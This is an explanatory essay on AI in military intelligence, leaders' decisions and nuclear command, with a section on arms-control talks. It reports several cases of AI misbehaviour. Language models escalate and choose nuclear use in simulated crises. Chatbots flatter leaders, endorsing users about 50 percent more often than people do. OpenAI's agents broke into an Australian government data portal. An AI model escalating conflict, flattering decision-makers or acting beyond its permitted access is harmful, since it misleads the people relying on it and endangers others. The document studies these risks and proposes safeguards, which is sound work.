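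CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", so either might have made the same error. The difference matters for secrecy, because putting signals intelligence into an ordinary commercial chatbot would be a serious breach. It is also unclear whether the model invented the nuclear link, misread an ambiguous item or repeated a mistake in an intercept.

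The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source and may be too strong, since boarding a ship doesn't always lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. That error, made without AI, damaged relations but didn't start a war. The 2026 operation was more dangerous in one respect, because armed Americans might have boarded without China's consent during a war nearby.

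The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command didn't answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command didn't immediately respond either. Without confirming or denying the story, a Pentagon official later told The Daily Beast that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and remained committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who want the two countries to set up ways to manage such risks without sharing algorithms or military models. A press search found no official Chinese reply.

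Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate this episode and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they also want to know about any significant failures of AI-enabled targeting that the government hasn't disclosed.

Simple arithmetic might have made the first readers more cautious. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and a model recognises 99 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among 10,000 ships, it will flag about ten that carry components and 100 that don't. A flagged ship therefore has only about a 9 percent chance of carrying them, even though the model classifies 99 percent of ships correctly. Other intelligence could raise that figure a lot, but only if it is independent of the model's answer.

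CNN's sources also said that AI tools had produced false information elsewhere in the intelligence community, and several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Officials said there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output, and some felt that AI was increasing the pressure to publish quickly. A useful minimum rule would be that nobody may launch an operation based on a report until a second analyst has opened the original sources, which in this case happened only after aircraft had taken off.

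### Telling a leader how sure the analysts are

Even an accurate assessment can mislead readers who misunderstand how much doubt it expresses. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

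British intelligence now uses a "probability yardstick" that defines phrases about likelihood as numerical ranges. "Likely" means 55 to 75 percent, for example, and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent. These definitions help only readers who remember them. In a study of how people understand climate reports, Budescu and colleagues found that readers tend to interpret such phrases as closer to fifty-fifty than intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the gap.

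Probability also differs from confidence in the evidence. An analyst may think a landing has a 60 percent chance after reading 30 good reports or one rumour. The estimate based on a rumour could change completely tomorrow, so it gives a leader more reason to wait, if waiting is safe. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets American analytic standards, therefore requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions and judgements.

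AI adds a third kind of uncertainty, about how reliable the tool is. If a model writes "high confidence", the phrase may only imitate the intelligence reports in its training data. An agency has to check how often such statements are right, as with the 94 percent score on the truck.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to explain the use of AI in intelligence assessments to senior officials. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers concluded that AI is valuable for assessment but can worsen the bias and uncertainty already present in intelligence work. They recommended layered reports that begin with a short, plain statement of the AI's part and its limits, followed by technical detail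 for readers who want it. They also proposed training for analysts and decision-makers, short, optional expert briefings before high-stakes decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems used in analysis.

The layered report suits a minister who has only a few minutes to read it. The optional briefing is a weaker safeguard, because leaders in a hurry need it most but will probably skip it. Making it compulsory before any use of force would add little burden. The study gathered views from people who produce and use intelligence, so it can't show whether its proposals lead to better decisions.

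A leader may also find several honest estimates more confusing than one. In 2011, estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from about 40 to 95 percent. President Obama later said he had treated the odds as roughly fifty-fifty. The range was still useful because it showed him that people with much the same evidence disagreed. If a model averages such estimates into "about 70 percent", the leader should still see the range.

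### Language models in simulated crises

These safeguards mostly concern facts. A model may also advise a leader on what to do, and researchers have used simulated crises to see which actions models tend to choose.

In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns while another model described the consequences of their actions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The CSIS Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark (2025) tests which actions models recommend in short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London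 set newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action that didn't have to match it.

| | Rivera and colleagues | Lamparth and colleagues | CSIS | Payne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4's untuned base version, Claude 2, Llama 2 | OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Seven, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
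| Size | Ten runs per model in each of three scenarios | 214 experts in teams, compared with simulated teams | 400 scenarios | 21 games, 329 turns |
| Choices | 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack | A set list of military and diplomatic actions | A few fixed answers per question | A ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war |
| Main result | All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict | Broad agreement with experts, but models could be more aggressive | Large differences between models | Nuclear use in about 95 percent of games |

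In the 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues, models entered arms races and occasionally launched nuclear attacks, even in runs that began without a crisis. This finding remains important even though the models are now outdated and the most violent was the untuned version of GPT-4, which no sensible headquarters would use as an adviser.

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, which makes their results easier to interpret. Models and experts often chose similar actions, but the models reacted differently to changes in the scenario and to strategic instructions. When the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among advisers, the simulated advisers agreed far too readily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the choices. A staff that asks one model to play five advisers may therefore get only one opinion.

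The CSIS study is closest to ordinary advice, because the models only recommended actions. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models also showed some bias by country, and often recommended milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An agency can check for this bias by submitting the same case again with the countries' names swapped. But a short scenario can't show how advice changes over weeks of tension.

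Payne's result is the most alarming because nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Most of these were limited tactical strikes rather than attacks on cities. No model chose to give way or surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive under a deadline, so a test without time pressure could make it look safer than it is.

We still can't infer much from the number about how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real leader. Payne built the games around nuclear crises, and the models had no cities or relatives of their own to lose. No people played the same games for comparison, and people take risks in games that they wouldn't take in office. The 21 games are also far from 21 independent tests, because the same three models played each other repeatedly.

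Advisers usually answer open questions instead of choosing from a list. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had language models give free-form answers in a crisis simulation, and found that the advice could differ in substance even when two prompts meant the same thing. Staff should therefore put an important question to the model in several ways and show the leader any conflicting answers.

None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes a leader's decision. A better test would follow the aircraft survey's design and record what teams of experts choose before and after some of the teams see a model's advice. If 20 percent of teams attacked without the advice and 40 percent attacked with it, reliably detecting that difference would take about 80 teams in each group, or several hundred experts. This is partly why researchers usually test models alone, which is much cheaper.

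### A president consults a chatbot

President Trump consulted a chatbot directly during a White House meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025, according to a Time magazine report relayed in Mediafax's *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro*. One person who was there said Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, about his presidency, his legacy and Venezuela. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many would celebrate.

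American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and some Venezuelans did celebrate. Time didn't report that Grok recommended the operation, and Washington was already preparing for his possible removal, so there is no good evidence that the chatbot caused the decision. Grok's answer was correct about the celebrations, but celebrations on the first day are little evidence of who will govern a month later. A leader who asks only about the first day may become overconfident even if the model makes no mistake.

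Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked for a private briefing by 11 November on how the White House keeps records of AI conversations. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they argue both the questions and the answers fall under the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official records public property. The National Archives has told agencies to keep AI material they rely on in decisions, but lets them judge when casual use becomes official. The safest rule for a question about capturing a foreign leader is to keep all the AI material.

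Flattery is a particular danger when AI advises leaders. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too agreeable. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants also tended to rate flattering answers as better, so a leader's satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor measure of its advice. Personal disputes differ from foreign policy, but people seeking advice on either often hope to hear that they are right.

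Leaders have always had human flatterers too. A chatbot differs mainly in that a leader can consult it at midnight with no colleague in the room, and no adviser has to defend its advice at the next morning's meeting. The chatbot's maker may also have its own interests. Musk was at the December meeting, and his company sells AI to the government.

Staff can test a model for flattery by giving it 100 old cases twice, once with a note that the leader favours action and once with a note that the leader opposes it. If the recommendation changes in 30 cases, the model's advice depends partly on the leader's view. Staff should then submit questions without that view and ask for the strongest case against each option. A human adviser should still read the answers, because a model can supply weak objections that make the favoured option look better.

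### Earlier warning, wider search and shared mistakes

AI brings substantial benefits when leaders would otherwise learn of events too late. Defense One reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that faster AI-enabled intelligence was allowing missions that would have been impossible years ago. Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 percent certainty.

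One correct forecast is hard to judge without the company's other forecasts. If the company made ten forecasts at 80 percent probability and was well calibrated, about eight would come true. American agencies were growing alarmed about Russian troops around the same time, so the software may have done more to confirm their warning than to bring it earlier. A government that buys such a tool should ask for all of the tool's past forecasts, with dates, and compare them with its own analysts' record.

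The case for using AI to search more material is stronger, because a person can check what it finds. A model can search 50,000 reports, written in a language only two analysts read, and return 20 that appear to mention fuel deliveries to a port. If five are irrelevant, an analyst loses a few minutes. Relevant reports that the model missed are harder to notice, so someone should also read a small random sample of those it didn't return.

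AI could also help with groupthink, the tendency of a close team to stop questioning its shared view. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against prevailing assessments. People in that role can lose influence because colleagues expect them to disagree. A model can generate ten alternative explanations with no career at risk, and an analyst can pursue the two worth checking. The unit didn't prevent the surprise of October 2023, which suggests that producing a contrary view is often easier than getting leaders to act on it.

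Agencies that use the same AI tool can agree too much because they may share its errors. Suppose three agencies each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a question. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in 1,000. If all three rely on one model's summary, they could all be wrong as often as one time in ten, and the leader would see the same reassuring agreement in both cases.

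Buying from different suppliers only partly solves this. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. At least one agency should therefore prepare important assessments from the original sources without a language model, and every agency should disclose which model it used.

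Bradley also warned that cheap AI fakes are eroding leaders' confidence in digital information, and said his own staff had played pranks on him with AI. A leader who has seen several convincing fakes may dismiss a real video of an attack. Source links help here too, because they let an analyst show who recorded the video and how it reached the agency.

Faster analysis can shorten deliberation or leave more time for it, depending on how the institution uses the time saved. In October 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers initially favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy took almost a week to announce a blockade, and several advisers changed their minds in that time. If software had produced a polished strike plan on the first morning, taking those extra days to deliberate might have seemed like unnecessary delay.

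A government can protect some of that time with a rule. If AI cuts the preparation of an assessment from two days to two hours, at least half a day of the saving must go to checking sources and hearing objections, unless waiting would cause serious harm. Anyone who claims that exception should write down why. On the public evidence about the Chinese ship, it isn't clear that waiting another half day would have harmed the United States.

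## Nuclear decisions and agreements between states

If a warning system reports nuclear missiles in flight, a leader has only minutes to respond. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take about 15 minutes or less. Faster analysis would leave more of that time for thinking, so nuclear forces have a strong reason to want AI. But launching nuclear weapons is also the decision that governments most widely say a person must make.

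### Four jobs in nuclear command

A launch depends on four jobs, and a person guards against a different mistake in each:

- *Early warning*: software can pick out launches in satellite and radar data. A person can recognise a false alarm, provided they can see evidence the software didn't produce.
- *Target planning*: software can match weapons with targets and draft options. A person can notice that an option described as limited would hit a base beside a city.
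- *Communications*: software can route an order around damaged links and check that it is genuine. A person can question an order that makes no sense in the circumstances.
- *Launch authority*: software could recommend a launch or start one. If a person has to act first, a software fault can't launch anything by itself.

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, and officers then verify the order and carry it out. As with the strike on the truck, keeping a person at the last step does little about earlier errors, such as a false warning.

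### What an alarm means

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. Suppose that each time a warning system checks the sky, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way. The system detects 99 percent of attacks, and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the checks when there is no attack. In 10 million checks there would be about 100 attacks, of which it would detect 99. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms:

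chance that an alarm means an attack = 99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

An independent second sensor helps a great deal. If a radar with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 91 percent. If the radar detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. But if one faulty program processes the data from both sensors, their agreement may add nothing, leaving the chance at 1 percent.

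The chance that an alarm is real also depends on politics. In a severe crisis, the estimated chance of an attack, before any alarm sounds, might be 1 in 1,000, and the same alarm would then signal a real attack about half the time. Someone has to judge how severe the crisis is, because satellite data can't show that.

Better software would reduce the problem without removing it. If the false-alarm rate were a hundred times lower and the chance of an attack were still 1 in 100,000, about half of alarms would be real. Testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a false alarm to show that the rate was that low. They couldn't measure the detection rate on real attacks, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

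In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and didn't report an attack. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed them. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

Keating says that people who want a human in the loop on nuclear decisions presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov worked in early warning and had no power to launch weapons. A promise that covers only the launch decision would let a government replace someone in his role with software.

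### What the nuclear powers have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two countries had said so together. Their statement set no rules for warning systems and included no way to check compliance.

The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" should cover Petrov's job, and probably the planning of options. Britain also promised that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it uses AI in its strategic systems.

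Russia has made no matching public promise about AI. Its doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to its president. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would still have to act, but they would do so without hearing from any political leader.

The defence act for 2025 set a general US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The 2024 framework had also banned removing people from actions critical to informing or executing such decisions. That framework has been rescinded, but a president can't rescind a statute in the same way.

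Liang reports that the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would ban AI and autonomy from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out a stricter proposal from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, whose separate bill would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

| | Early warning | Target planning | Communications | Launch |
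|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | If critical | If critical | If critical | Yes |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes |
| US defence act for 2025 | Not directly | Not directly | Yes | Yes |
| Senate committee's clause for 2027 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The last row is unclear because AI can contribute to a decision without making it. The clause could be read as forbidding only a launch ordered by a machine, or more broadly, in which case it might also forbid using a language model to summarise the warning data for the president. Congress should settle this in the text, because a president with ten minutes to decide won't have time to get legal advice.

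A good argument for Gillibrand's approach is that a president, like a commander with a target list, chooses from options that others have prepared. But computers have helped calculate nuclear plans for decades, and a ban would have to distinguish learned models from ordinary arithmetic. A narrower rule might let software do the calculations but require people to choose the targets and write down the assumptions.

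The three largest nuclear powers also met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February without a successor (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026).

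### Voluntary agreements on military AI

Agreements about military AI in general have more members but weaker support from the main rivals. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023. States that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews of weapons, train users, test systems throughout their life and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final one dropped it. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

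The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China declined. The blueprint restored the sentence on nuclear weapons. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

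The fall from about 60 to 35 states suggests that an agreement can lose members even when it is not binding. It doesn't necessarily mean that states have become less careful with military AI, since some may have objected to particular wording or waited to see what the United States did.

UN General Assembly resolutions attract far more votes. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These resolutions put pressure on governments but don't bind them. The United States voted for one on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against another in 2025.

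### The Geneva talks

States try to turn that support into rules at the UN's talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. The convention doesn't cover nuclear weapons, and its work on autonomous weapons leaves out most decision-support software.

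A group of government experts had met for three years before the review conference of November 2026. In March, ThePrint reported that the group's draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. This was progress because the group included states that disagree strongly about a treaty. The ICRC wrote in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft reflected areas of convergence among the parties.

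Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Russia had used a similar tactic in 2024, when, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024), its objections to observers taking part pushed a whole annual meeting into informal session.

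The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one.

Both reactions are reasonable. The parties discussed the subject for more than ten years and now have to draft something, but the weapons may change considerably before the experts finish.

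The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such rules might allow a drone that searches a short stretch of road for missile launchers, within limits of time and area, but would ban one that searches the same road for men with rifles.

InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026) cites some observers and former officers who say that states should be ready to negotiate outside the UN framework. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this and concluded a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty changed the practice of many armies, but several European members have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably face the same problem, since the states best able to build the weapons could stay out.

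| | Who joined | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024; not China or Russia | Legal reviews, training, testing, ability to switch systems off | Nobody; members meet to share practice |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending; not the US or China | 20 voluntary principles | Nobody |
| UN committee resolution, 2026 | 163 states in favour | Calls for negotiations | Nobody |
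| Weapons convention, November 2026 | 128 parties, by consensus | Two more years to develop an instrument | Not yet decided |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are almost identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

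The agreement followed several cases of AI agents breaking into websites. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that its agents had hacked an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. The channel is supposed to help them do that.

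In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

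Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement would be much broader than the 2024 statement because it would also cover conventional war.

The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* adds that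 it is unclear whether the two countries agreed on a written mechanism.

Bessent's wording would probably change little even if both governments accepted it, because a commander who approves 1,000 targets after a glance is still "involved". The word "major" also needs a definition, because an autonomous drone that sinks one patrol boat could start a larger war.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but a press search in early December found no report of the outcome. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says the two countries were preparing for it through their trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who mainly handle economic affairs, had led the first round. They can speak for their leaders, but a channel for military incidents also needs officers who can stop an operation.

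### The objections to binding limits

The most common objection to binding limits is that nobody can verify software. Under New START, inspectors could visit bases and count missiles. But two otherwise identical drones might differ in whether they wait for an operator's approval, and an update could remove that requirement in minutes, so inspecting a drone's code wouldn't show what it would run later.

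This is a strong objection to limiting what software a force may possess, but a treaty could instead require evidence about how forces used their weapons. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a method in 2013. The weapon records each attack, including the operator's decision, and the force calculates a short code from that record. The force gives the code to an international body at once but keeps the record secret. If someone later alleges a breach, investigators examine the record and recalculate the code. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so a match shows that nobody has changed the record since the force submitted the code.

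A match wouldn't prove that the record was true when the weapon made it. A force could also leave out an attack, so investigators would compare the records with wreckage, satellite images and witness accounts. These comparisons could catch some cheating, particularly if the force had to submit codes every day.

The other objection is that rivals will cheat and gain an advantage. A simple comparison helps to show when this is likely. Suppose cheating brings a benefit *G*, the chance of getting caught is *p*, and the cost of getting caught is *L*. On these terms, complying makes sense if

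*p* × *L* > *G*

If investigators catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the benefit to deter cheating. A binding limit on drones that can keep attacking while an enemy jams their radio links would be fragile, because the benefit of cheating may be large and the chance of proving it small.

Automating nuclear launch would save a few minutes at most, and the state that did it would share the danger of a false alarm with its rival. A government therefore has good reasons to keep a person in charge even if its rival doesn't. The main exception is a government that fears a sudden attack will kill its leaders before they can respond, the fear that led to the Soviet Perimeter system. Protecting leaders and their communications would reduce that fear more safely than automating the launch.

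Past treaties offer mixed evidence on whether a ban can hold without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. However, blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons didn't, so this is weak evidence that a ban would hold for something as useful as autonomous drones.

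The case for binding limits is therefore strongest when the limits are narrow. States could start with nuclear launch and with autonomous weapons that target people, where many already support a ban. A treaty can be useful without perfect verification because it gives lawyers a rule to apply, engineers a requirement to build in and soldiers a reason to refuse orders that violate it. But it shouldn't be the only protection, and a state shouldn't dismantle its defences because a rival has signed.

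### Notification, hotlines and shared tests

States that can't agree on limits can still reduce misunderstandings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future but expects the two countries to talk about serious accidents.

*Notification* means telling another state about an activity before that state misinterprets it. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other of ballistic-missile launches in advance. A similar rule could require each side to share the dates, area and a contact number for large exercises with autonomous ships or aircraft. Neither side would have to reveal its software.

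Unplanned incidents are harder to handle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, China specialist Paul Triolo says governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for warning each other. Without that reporting requirement, a government may not know an incident has happened. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks and says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command.

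Here is how the channel might work if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network at 02:00:

1. The company stops the agent at 02:20 and tells its government by 03:00.
2. An American duty officer sends the time, the affected systems and the internet addresses the agent used.
3. Chinese engineers check those details against their own records and block the addresses.
4. The American side confirms that the agent has stopped, and sends logs within a day.

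The details matter because a real attacker would also claim the break-in was an accident. The claim becomes more believable if the warning comes before China has found the problem and includes information that helps end the intrusion. Both sides would have to protect such reports, since a list of affected systems is also useful to hackers, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend partly on whether they do.

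A *hotline* also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The governments could call each other at random times every month and record how long it takes to reach someone with authority. A median time of six minutes would be misleading if one call in five went unanswered.

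The Chinese and US armed forces already have some practice in holding safety talks. Their crisis-communication group met in Washington in early November 2026, and their naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These officers could fairly easily add a procedure for uncrewed vessels. For example, a ship that meets a drone boat could have a number to call and an agreed signal for telling the boat's operators to turn it away.

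*Shared testing methods* would let states compare safeguards without exchanging models. Each state could run the same published crisis scenarios on its own systems and report how often those systems recommended nuclear use, as researchers have done with commercial models. States could also agree on how to measure a false-alarm rate, including what counts as an independent trial. A state could report false results or train its model on the published scenarios, so a good score would not prove that a system is safe. But a state may still discover a dangerous fault in its own system by running the test, even if it never shares its scores.
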